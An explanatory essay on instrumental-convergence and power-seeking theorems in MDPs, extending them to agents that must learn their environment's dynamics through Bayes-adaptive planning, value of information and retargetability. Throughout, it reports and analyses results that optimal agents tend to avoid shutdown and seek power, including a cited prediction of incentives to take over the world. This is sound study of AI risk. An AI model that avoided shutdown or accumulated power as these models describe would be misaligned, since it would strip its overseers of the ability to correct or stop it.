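# Instrumental convergence for agents that must learn how their environment works

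## What power-seeking theorems assume about the environment

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. The usual example is staying in operation, because a coffee-fetching machine and a theorem-proving machine both fail if someone switches them off first. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the idea because it seems to allow predictions about a system whose final goals nobody knows. Since the mid-2010s, a few of them have formalised it in theorems about the best possible behaviour in an environment whose workings are given. Actual agents have to learn how their environment works, often by trying things, and it is far from obvious that the same predictions hold for them.

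*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values raises an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these values. His first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Bostrom credited the idea to two papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had described "basic drives" in advanced AI systems.

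Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain things would help with most goals and the claim that most intelligent agents would pursue them. The second does not follow from the first, Thorstad argues, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. An agent may also fail to pursue something helpful because it has no way to know that it would help. Bostrom allowed for this in part. He wrote that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the instrumental values they face, so he mainly discussed superintelligent ones. But recognising these values also takes evidence, and a highly intelligent agent may have very little when it is new to an environment.

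### Markov decision processes and POWER

Most of the theorems model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and the environment's dynamics, which give the probability of each next state for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

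The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from that state.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the best-known theorems on this model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their basic object is the visit distribution, which records how often the agent is expected to visit each state under a given policy and starting state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The set of all visit distributions available from a state therefore represents the agent's options there.

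They then define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where each goal is a reward function, an assignment of reward to every state. If V(s, R) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R, and E stands for the average over some distribution of reward functions, the definition is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E( V(s, R) − R(s) )

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step. Without that factor, the result would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

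In a small environment from the same paper, the agent can first enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never go back. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent can only get that state's reward, so POWER is 1/2, the expected value of one draw. The right room has two states in which the agent can settle, and it picks the better one, so POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. In the left room the agent can settle in only one of the two states and can visit the other at most every second step, so POWER is lower than 2/3 and approaches 7/12, about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

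### The counting argument

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions it averages over. For example, if the distribution puts all its weight on rewarding shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues used a counting argument to get a result that does not depend on choosing a particular distribution.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the argument with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills them. If they go right, they can choose a cherry or an apple. Suppose a utility function assigns 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. A player who maximises it goes left. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best, so the player goes right in both cases. The only other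 arrangement that ranks death first swaps the values of the cherry and the apple, and the same two swaps with death then produce two more utility functions that send the player right.

| Utility function | Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function that ranks death highest | 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| Same, death and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Same, death and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |
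| Second function that ranks death highest | 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| Same, death and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| Same, death and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six functions favour survival. The argument depends only on there being two outcomes to the right and one to the left, not on which goals are sensible.

The six rows form an orbit, the set of all functions produced by reshuffling the same numbers among the outcomes. Turner and colleagues count a statement as true for "most reward functions" if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as the reverse statement does. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split qualifies. But where one side offers strictly more options, they also prove that the reverse statement is not true for most reward functions, so at least some orbits have a real majority. They acknowledge that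 counting every member of an orbit equally is a choice, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### What the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues say that one state offers at least as many options as another if its visit distributions include a copy of the other's after some states swap labels. Their first main result is that such a state has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions, at every discount rate. A companion result covers actions. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region a second action leads to, and the agent can enter these regions only by taking those actions. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, again for most reward functions. This is option-seeking, which means choosing actions that leave more later outcomes attainable. In their example of a robot crossing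 a room with a vase in it, optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because doing so strictly reduces what the robot can bring about later.

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments. Broader results hold for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case in which γ equals 1. For these agents, only the states they end up in or cycle through for ever affect the total. They tend to end up in larger sets of such final states and cycles, and they tend not to settle in any single given state. A robot may still pass through the centre of a room or pause there. Shutdown is different because MDPs often represent it as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, so entering it means settling in it. Hence, for most reward functions, these agents avoid shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands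 of final screens, compared with only one for a player who dies at once.

Optimal policies do not always lead to the state with the highest POWER. In one of the paper's examples, with γ equal to 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Where the true dynamics enter

These results all take the environment's dynamics as given. One finds the visit distributions available from a state by running each policy through the actual transition probabilities and recording where it leads. POWER averages the best value among those distributions over many reward functions. The optimal policy for a reward function is the one that achieves the best value, and whether one region contains a copy of another also depends on the actual transitions. None of these calculations uses the agent's beliefs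 about what its actions do. Turner and colleagues point out that, as a consequence, some policy has the reader choosing a winning lottery ticket, although it would be strange to say the reader has the power to win.

In the small Pac-Man game, the majority for going right depends on what the player believes about the ghost's position. Suppose the player cannot see the ghost and thinks it equally likely to be on either side, with the fruit on the other. Left and right then have the same expected utility under all six functions in the table, and the majority disappears. Now suppose the player is 90 per cent sure, wrongly, that the ghost is on the right. The player then goes left, into the ghost, under the four functions that rank a fruit first, and right, to safety, under the two that rank death first. Only the player's beliefs have changed; the true dynamics and the optimal policy for each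 function are the same throughout.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the main restrictions on their theorems. The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs, while most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. Irregular randomness in an environment can also break the symmetries that the proofs need. They expect the key conclusions to generalise, and they conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) made a stronger prediction, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He later called the focus on optimal policies "a red herring for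 alignment" (alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend). He wrote this in a post about the sequel, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, which replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability.

Other critics object to how the environment is described. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise these states as similar and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it abandons the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Although the mathematics still holds, the objection shows that the count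 depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, which is a reason not to read four in six as a probability.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) avoids some of the special assumptions by using finite decision trees and allowing any utility function over final outcomes. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. A randomly chosen utility function is then strictly more likely to favour the more powerful position than the less powerful one. His trees include chance events, but the probability of each branch is fixed in advance, and the agent plans with those probabilities.

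### Known chance and ignorance

Turner and colleagues likewise allow random dynamics, but this does not cover uncertainty about what the dynamics are. *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of MIT course notes, explains in a margin note that a stochastic transition function draws a new state each time, but the function itself is not chosen at random.

Two coins illustrate the difference. The agent knows that the first lands heads exactly half the time. The second is biased to land heads either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time, and the agent considers the two biases equally likely. The agent therefore assigns a probability of one half to heads on the first toss of either coin.

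After one toss they no longer do. If the first coin comes up heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is still one half, because there was nothing to learn. A head from the second coin is evidence about its bias, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence. The agent's probability for a hypothesis before the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. The rule is:

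posterior = prior × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / overall probability of the evidence

The hypothesis that the coin favours heads has a prior of 0.5, and the probability of a head under it is 0.8, so their product is 0.4. The overall probability of a head is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. After one head, the posterior is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second head would raise the posterior to about 0.94, and a tail would return it to 0.5.

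Suppose the agent wins a point whenever it calls a toss correctly, and that the second coin does favour heads. The theorems describe the optimal policy for the true dynamics, which calls heads from the first toss and averages 0.8 points per toss. An agent with the prior above can expect only 0.5 points on the first toss and, by its own estimate, 0.68 on the second. Its average climbs towards 0.8 as it sees more tosses. If the states describe only the physical world, the learning agent's situation is not an MDP, because its probability for the next head depends on all the tosses it has seen.

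## Planning when the dynamics are unknown

The coin-calling agent's situation becomes an MDP again if the state includes the agent's current belief about the bias, which can replace the whole history of tosses. After one head, the agent is 80 per cent confident that the coin favours heads. By its own estimate, the next toss has a 68 per cent chance of raising that confidence to about 94 per cent and a 32 per cent chance of returning it to 50 per cent. The agent can calculate these transition probabilities between beliefs without knowing the bias.

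### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

An MDP built in this way is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), defines each of its states as a pair, called a hyper-state, consisting of the physical state s and the agent's belief b about the dynamics. The actions are the same as in the original problem, and so are the rewards if the agent knows them.

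The transition rule has two parts. The probability that action a leads to physical state s′ is an average over the rival hypotheses h, weighted by how strongly the agent believes each one:

P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(h) × P(s′ | s, a, h)

After seeing where the action led, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief to the posterior b′. This second part involves no chance, because the old belief and the observed transition determine b′.

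The Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal values in an MDP, sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of reward now and discounted value later. For hyper-states it becomes:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) ]

A policy that achieves this maximum in every hyper-state is Bayes-optimal, which means no other policy has a higher expected reward under the agent's prior.

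Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that the dynamics of the augmented problem are known, so one can in principle solve it like any other MDP. "Known" here means only that the agent knows how its beliefs would change after each possible observation and how likely it considers each observation. If its prior gives little weight to the truth, those probabilities can be badly wrong, and the Bayes-optimal policy is still the best one by the agent's own estimate.

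In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba, who paired the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises the past. Martin developed the Bayesian treatment in 1967, and later authors usually cite Duff's thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), for the name "Bayes-adaptive". *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies the same construction to agents that must satisfy a formal specification in an environment with unknown dynamics.

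### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and an untried action that gives either 1 every time (the good case) or 0 every time (the bad case). The agent assigns the good case a prior probability of p, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A constant reward of r per step is then worth r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r, so always taking the safe action is worth 5, and always taking the untried action is worth 10 in the good case.

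One trial settles which case holds. In the good case the agent receives 1 and keeps taking the new action, for a total of 10. In the bad case it receives 0 once and goes back to the safe action, which is worth 5 from the next step on, or 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from now. So:

value of a trial = 10p + 4.5(1 − p)

The trial is worth more than 5 when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The agent gains nothing by waiting, because after the safe action it would face the same choice with the same belief. At p = 0.2 the trial is worth 5.6, so the Bayes-optimal agent makes it, even though it thinks the action will probably give no reward.

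Designers of learning agents often add a reward bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, since many agents would otherwise explore too little. The calculation above has no such bonus. The trial is attractive because the agent can foresee that it will keep the new action if it proves worthwhile and drop it if it does not. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) make the general point in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that a Bayes-optimal agent values reducing uncertainty only for the future reward it may bring.

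Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe planning under unknown dynamics as planning through one's own learning. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a guaranteed reward. It can also accept a penalty to inspect a nearby bush, which is a better source of food in 10 per cent of cases. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the Bayes-optimal caterpillar inspects the bush, and returns to the weed permanently if the bush is no better. If γ is low, it stays on the weed without inspecting the bush.

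The discount rate has the same effect in the example of the untried action. For a general γ, trying the action is worthwhile when p is above (1 − γ) / (2 − γ), which is one third when γ is 0.5 and about 1 per cent when γ is 0.99. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore never learn whether the untried action is better. With γ at 0.9 and p at 0.05, the agent chooses the safe action, even if the untried one would have given twice the reward. It then repeats that choice for ever, because the safe action produces no evidence that could change its estimate of p.

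Having to learn also lowers the agent's expected reward when it does explore. If someone told it in advance which case held, it could expect 10p + 5(1 − p), which is 6 at p = 0.2, compared with 5.6 when it has to find out. Guez and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal policy can never be expected to do better than the optimal policy of an agent with a correct model. The difference tends to arise early. In a racing example from the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bayes-optimal driver first drives and brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, which takes time in the first training episode. Once the agent has identified its environment, the Bayes-optimal policy and the optimal policy coincide.

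### When the bad case is a trap

Now suppose that in the bad case the untried action leads to a trap, which is a set of states that the agent can never leave and where it can get little reward. Here the trap is a single state where the reward is 0. The second term of the calculation disappears, so the trial is worth only 10p and beats the safe action only when p is above 50 per cent. At p = 0.2 the trial is worth 2 instead of 5.6, so the agent now chooses the safe action, even though its goal and its confidence in the good case are the same as before.

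More patience does not change this threshold. The trial is worth p / (1 − γ) and the safe action is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), so γ cancels when we compare them. In this example, very far-sighted agents are therefore no more willing than short-sighted ones to risk a trap, although they will try almost anything if failure sets them back only a step or so.

For most reward functions, the theorems of Turner and colleagues predict that a far-sighted optimal agent avoids shutdown, and shutdown is a trap for any agent that gets little reward from it. A learning agent avoids what it believes to be a trap, but its belief may be wrong. Let p be the probability it assigns to an untried action being harmless and valuable. If p is 0.6 and the action actually leads to the trap, the Bayes-optimal agent takes it on the first step, because it estimates that trying the action is worth 6 and staying safe is worth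 5. The optimal policy for the true dynamics would never take that action. If the action is actually harmless and valuable, an agent with p at 0.4 makes the opposite error and never tries it.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know of any safe action to fall back on. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with actions a and b. In the first, a gives a reward of 1 per step and b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. No learning algorithm can do well in both, because the agent has to make its first choice before it has any evidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A Bayes-optimal policy still exists, which picks whichever action the prior favours, but how well it does depends entirely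 on whether the prior is right.

Many guarantees for learning algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, or that someone periodically resets the agent to its starting state. These assumptions can be reasonable in a simulator, but Plaut and colleagues object that they do not suit a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

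### Why agents need shortcuts

The agent in the example has to consider only three beliefs: its prior, certainty of the good case and certainty of the bad case. Larger problems involve many more. If every physical state can follow every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|^t reachable hyper-states at a horizon of t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. With ten physical states and a horizon of ten steps, there are ten billion hyper-states. Bellman called this growth the "problem of the expanding grid". According to Wang and colleagues, there is no efficient way in general to compute the Bayes-optimal policy, or even to approximate it with a guarantee.

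The multi-armed bandit problem is an important exception. In it, an agent chooses repeatedly among independent options, like a gambler facing several slot machines. Duff and Barto explain that it is optimal to always choose the option with the highest Gittins index, a number that can be computed for each option separately. This works because choosing one option doesn't change the others. In most environments, though, an action changes which actions are available next.

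Guez and colleagues developed an approximation for the general case. Their program repeatedly draws a possible environment from the agent's current belief and simulates a course of action in it, then combines the results in a search tree. Guez and colleagues prove that the program's estimates converge on the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze task it collected an average reward of about 965, against 818 for the next best method. On an easier task it only narrowly beat the runner-up, 387.6 to 386. More recent work, such as *VariBASed* (2026), uses large neural networks to approximate the beliefs, the dynamics and the policy.

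Cheaper methods give up more, and two of them make quite different choices in the example above.

The first agent plans using average dynamics. *EUBRL* (2025) describes how such an agent averages its hypotheses into a single "mean MDP", solves it, acts, updates its belief and repeats. The agent learns from what it observes, but its plans don't account for future learning. When the bad case is harmless, it treats the untried action as yielding a reward of p per step. At p = 0.2 that is worse than 0.5, so it never tries the action. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, such a method may never gather the information needed to recognise it.

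When the bad case is a trap, the same agent is too cautious in another way. Suppose that in the good case the action leaves the agent where it started, so one successful trial proves that the action is always safe. In the average dynamics, however, every further attempt carries the same probability 1 − p of falling into the trap. An agent that plans on averages therefore values repeating the action at p / (1 − 0.9p), which is more than 5 only when p is above 10/11, about 91 per cent. When p is between 50 and 91 per cent, it rejects an action that the Bayes-optimal agent would try.

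Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, takes the other approach. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the agent draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current belief, works out the optimal policy for that hypothesis, and acts as if it were true. If the agent in the example makes a new draw at every step, it draws the good case and tries the action with probability p each time. Until then it takes the safe action, which leaves its belief unchanged, so at p = 0.2 it takes five steps on average to try the action.

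That delay matters little if the bad case is harmless, but Thompson sampling is dangerous if the bad case is a trap, because the agent ignores the hypotheses it did not draw. Even if the agent is 99 per cent sure that an action leads to a trap, it has a 63 per cent chance of taking that action within a hundred steps, and will eventually do so. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the agent keeps one draw for a whole episode, which slows this down but does not prevent it. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Thompson sampling tends to explore too much.

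The table gives the expected discounted reward of each kind of agent at p = 0.2, averaged over the two cases and weighted by the agent's own prior.

| Agent | Bad case pays 0 but is reversible | Bad case is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Told in advance which case holds | 6 | 6 |
| Bayes-optimal | 5.6 | 5 |
| Plans on average dynamics | 5 | 5 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw each step | 5.4 | 2.9 |

### What information is worth

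The value of information is the gain in expected reward from learning something before a later choice. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) measures it by comparing the Bayes-optimal policy with a policy that plans as if it would never update its beliefs. In the reversible version of the example, the value of information is 5.6 − 5 = 0.6. In the trap version it is zero, because the only way to learn anything is to take the risk.

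The value of perfect information is the gain from learning the truth at no cost before choosing. If V(a, h) is the value of committing to action a when hypothesis h is true, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs, then:

value of perfect information = E( max over a of V(a, h) ) − max over a of E( V(a, h) )

At p = 0.2 this is 6 − 5 = 1 in both versions. If the bad case is reversible, the agent can get 0.6 of that by experimenting. If it is a trap, the agent can get that value only from another source, such as a person who already knows what the action does. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) uses a related quantity to guide exploration. For each action, the agent estimates the expected gain from learning the action's exact value, which is positive only if the answer might change the agent's choice. It adds this gain to the action's expected value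 and picks the action with the highest total. This rule considers only the next piece of information, but it takes much less computation than solving the full problem.

The value of perfect information is never negative. An agent that knows which hypothesis is true can choose the best action for it, which is at least as good as the action it would have chosen without knowing. This holds under every hypothesis, so it also holds on average. The same reasoning applies to partial evidence, because an agent can always respond to a new observation by doing what it would have done anyway. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, and mentions that Frank Ramsey had also done so in an unpublished note. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends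 the result to agents that are not certain of what they have observed.

The theorem concerns an average taken before the evidence arrives. A failed trial in the reversible example lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward from 5.6 to 5, and an unlucky run of coin tosses can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion about the coin's bias. Neither contradicts the theorem, because the agent allowed for such outcomes when it decided to look.

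The theorem also requires that the agent loses nothing by observing and keeps the same options afterwards. A trial that may end in a trap fails this condition because it can remove the safe action, so it can be worse than not knowing, even though it provides information. Wheeler reports the standard view that supposed exceptions to the theorem all involve a hidden loss of this sort. Other agents can also cause such a loss. If a rival finds out that the agent has learned something and responds by changing its own behaviour, the agent's options no longer lead to the same outcomes.

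Good's proof also assumes that the agent has an exact probability for everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* considers agents whose beliefs are imprecise, such as one that puts p somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6 without committing to a single figure. Under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents, free evidence is not always worth having, so Good's guarantee fails.

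## What power means to an agent with uncertain beliefs

Turner and colleagues define POWER as the best value an agent can attain, averaged over many reward functions. It can only be calculated from the environment's true dynamics. An agent that has only beliefs about those dynamics may be unable to use some of the options its environment offers. Two more quantities then matter: the value the agent could attain if it learned the dynamics before acting, and the value it can attain without learning them first.

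### True, informed and uninformed POWER

Let v(π, h, R) be the discounted average reward per step that policy π earns after the current state, if h describes the dynamics and R is the reward function. A policy here can respond to everything the agent has observed so far, so some policies experiment first and settle later. If h* stands for the true dynamics, b(h) for the agent's probability for hypothesis h, and E for the average over reward functions, the three quantities are:

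true POWER = E( max over π of v(π, h*, R) )

informed POWER = Σ b(h) × E( max over π of v(π, h, R) )

uninformed POWER = E( max over π of Σ b(h) × v(π, h, R) )

Informed POWER lets the agent pick a different policy for each hypothesis. Uninformed POWER makes it pick one policy for all of them.

Informed POWER is therefore never less than uninformed POWER. For any one reward function, this is the earlier result that the value of perfect information is never negative, applied to whole policies instead of single actions. The inequality still holds after averaging over reward functions.

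The difference between informed and uninformed POWER is how much the agent gains, averaged over reward functions, by learning the truth in advance instead of finding it out for itself. The difference excludes what the agent could gain by experimenting, because some of its policies already do that. In the earlier example of a safe action and an untried one, with p = 0.2, the gain in total discounted reward was 0.4 when the bad case was reversible and 1 when it was a trap.

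True POWER can be higher or lower than either of the other quantities, because the agent's beliefs can be wrong. For example, an agent may be certain that a door leads to a choice of outcomes when it leads to a dead end.

Turner and colleagues noted that their definition counts a winning lottery ticket among a person's options. Informed POWER counts it too, because under every hypothesis about which ticket wins, someone who knows the winning ticket can buy it. Uninformed POWER gives it almost no weight, because any one ticket wins under only a tiny share of the hypotheses. Of the three definitions, uninformed POWER is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by having the power to do something.

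### A room with two buttons

Suppose an agent faces two buttons. One leads to outcome X and the other to outcome Y, and the agent thinks the two arrangements are equally likely. It knows the reward per step for each outcome. Across reward functions, these rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in Turner and colleagues' small environment.

In the first version of the example, the agent can press only one button, once, and then stays with the result forever. An informed agent presses the button for the better outcome and expects 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This is also the true POWER, whichever button leads to which outcome. An uninformed agent is equally likely to get the better or the worse outcome from either button, so it expects 1/2. A dead end with a single outcome also gives 1/2, so by its own estimate the uninformed agent has no more power with two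 outcomes available than it would have in the dead end.

In the second version, the buttons stay within reach and the agent can press one at every step. The first press earns 1/2 on average and shows which button is which. Every later step then earns 2/3. Uninformed POWER is therefore:

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

| Agent | POWER |
|---|---|
| Informed | 0.667 |
| Uninformed, can press again, γ = 0.99 | 0.665 |
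| Uninformed, can press again, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed, can press again, γ = 0.5 | 0.583 |
| Uninformed, one press only | 0.5 |
| Dead end with one outcome | 0.5 |

As the agent becomes more patient, its ignorance becomes less of a disadvantage. If going back to the buttons took a few extra steps, the figures would be somewhat lower but would still approach 2/3.

A mistaken agent can do worse than an ignorant one. Suppose an agent can press only once and wrongly believes, with 90 per cent confidence, that the left button leads to X. It expects an average value of about 0.63 (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3). But it always gets the outcome it likes less, which is worth 1/3 on average, so it would have done better in the dead end.

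### Retargetability

The original theorems cover only optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability, a property that a decision procedure can have if it has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. They write p(X | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X when the setting is θ. A setting favours A over B if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some reshuffling of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if n reshufflings do this and no two ever produce the same new setting.

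The main theorem is that, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. The proof is a counting argument in which each setting that favours A yields n settings that favour B, and none of these overlap. In the simplified Pac-Man game, n is 2, which gives the four-to-two split found earlier. In the small environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, the agent can settle in three states other than shutdown. The original theorem showed that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of each orbit, and the new one raises this bound to three quarters.

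A procedure can be retargetable without being sensible. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimise utility, for agents that choose at random among all options above some threshold, and for agents that only tend to prefer better options. In one of their examples, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

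In one of their examples, the agent has to learn which of five actions is best. Each action has a fixed but unknown reward, and the agent has 100 trials. On most trials it takes the action that looks best so far, and on a fraction ε of them it experiments. After the trials, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. By their bound, the chance that it finds the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 92 per cent if ε is 0.1. They conclude that the procedure is 4-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four. The agent doesn't need advance knowledge here because no action removes another, and the argument would fail if one of the five ended the experiment.

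### Options as the agent believes them to be

In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to outcome lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose the agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. Suppose also that set B contains n copies of set A, each made by swapping the labels of some outcomes, and that these swaps leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged. Then the utility functions that favour B again outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit.

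The proof treats each lottery as a list of numbers, and it works whether those numbers are the true probabilities or only the agent's own estimates. The theorem therefore applies to the lotteries that the agent believes its actions lead to.

Suppose the agent must choose between a dead end with outcome Z and the two-button room, where it can press one button once. If it knows what the buttons do, the room offers a choice between X for certain and Y for certain. Each option is a copy of the dead end's lottery with the outcome relabeled, so the room is favored by at least two to one. If the agent does not know which button gives which outcome, both buttons give the same lottery, an even chance of X or Y. The room then offers two actions but only one lottery, and relabeling outcomes cannot turn a certain outcome into an even chance, so the theorem no longer applies.

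The uninformed agent's choice now depends on the numbers in the utility function. If the three utilities are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, it chooses the room only when the dead end is worth 0, which is two of the six orderings. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it chooses the room in four of the six. With independent uniform rewards, it chooses the room exactly half the time, compared with two thirds for an informed agent.

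Partial knowledge restores some of the tendency to choose the room, but not the guarantee. If the agent is 80 per cent sure which button is which, it chooses the room for 60 per cent of uniformly drawn rewards. But with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, it prefers the dead end in four of the six orderings, because an 80 per cent chance of 10 is worth less than a certain 9. The same happens at any level of confidence below 100 per cent if the middle utility is close enough to the top one.

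Being able to press again has the same effect as greater confidence. With γ at 0.9, an agent that experiments once and then settles on X spends 95 per cent of its discounted time in X and 5 per cent in Y, which is as good as one irreversible press with 95 per cent confidence. As γ approaches 1, the two lotteries approach certainty and the two-to-one majority returns. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar conjecture about computation, that a procedure converging on one that has the tendency should usually show the tendency itself after a finite time. For a learning agent, this would still require its early mistakes to leave the important options open.

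Under the definition, a set contains any number of copies of itself, as Turner and Tadepalli note. So when the two buttons give identical lotteries, the theorem formally favours the left button over the right by a thousand to one, and also the right over the left. Both statements are trivially true, because no utility function strictly favours either button.

### Applying the theorems to belief states

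The Bayes-adaptive MDP has hyper-states that each pair a physical state with a belief. Applying the original MDP theorems directly to it causes a problem, which the two-button room illustrates.

After a single press, the agent is in X or Y and knows which button leads where. There are four final hyper-states:

| | Left button leads to X | Left button leads to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is in X | Pressed left | Pressed right |
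| Agent is in Y | Pressed right | Pressed left |

A reward function that gives 1 in X and 0 in Y rewards both hyper-states in the top row. The theorems would count every way of placing those two rewards in the table, which gives six reward functions. Only two depend on the physical outcome alone (top row or bottom row). Another two reward the agent if a particular hypothesis is true, whatever it does (left column or right column). The last two reward the hyper-states on a diagonal, which amounts to rewarding the agent for pressing a particular button, and an agent that knows nothing about the buttons can get that reward every time.

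These extra reward functions inflate the agent's apparent power. The room's POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62, if the rewards of the four hyper-states are independent and uniform, but 0.5 if rewards depend only on X and Y. In most tasks, rewards depend on what happens in the world and not on what the agent believes about it, so 0.5 is the relevant figure. Turner and Tadepalli's version of an orbit can exclude implausible settings, including rewards that depend on beliefs. But a permitted reshuffling must then move all the hyper-states of a physical state together, which makes it harder for one region to count as a copy of another.

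An agent also rarely returns to an earlier belief. The broader results of Turner and colleagues, including the one about shutdown, concern the states an agent settles in or the cycles it repeats forever. With the coin from earlier, which had only two possible biases, a head followed by a tail returned the agent to its original belief. If the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the agent's belief would depend on its counts of heads and tails. Those counts only grow, so the agent would never be in the same hyper-state twice, and there would be no cycles to compare.

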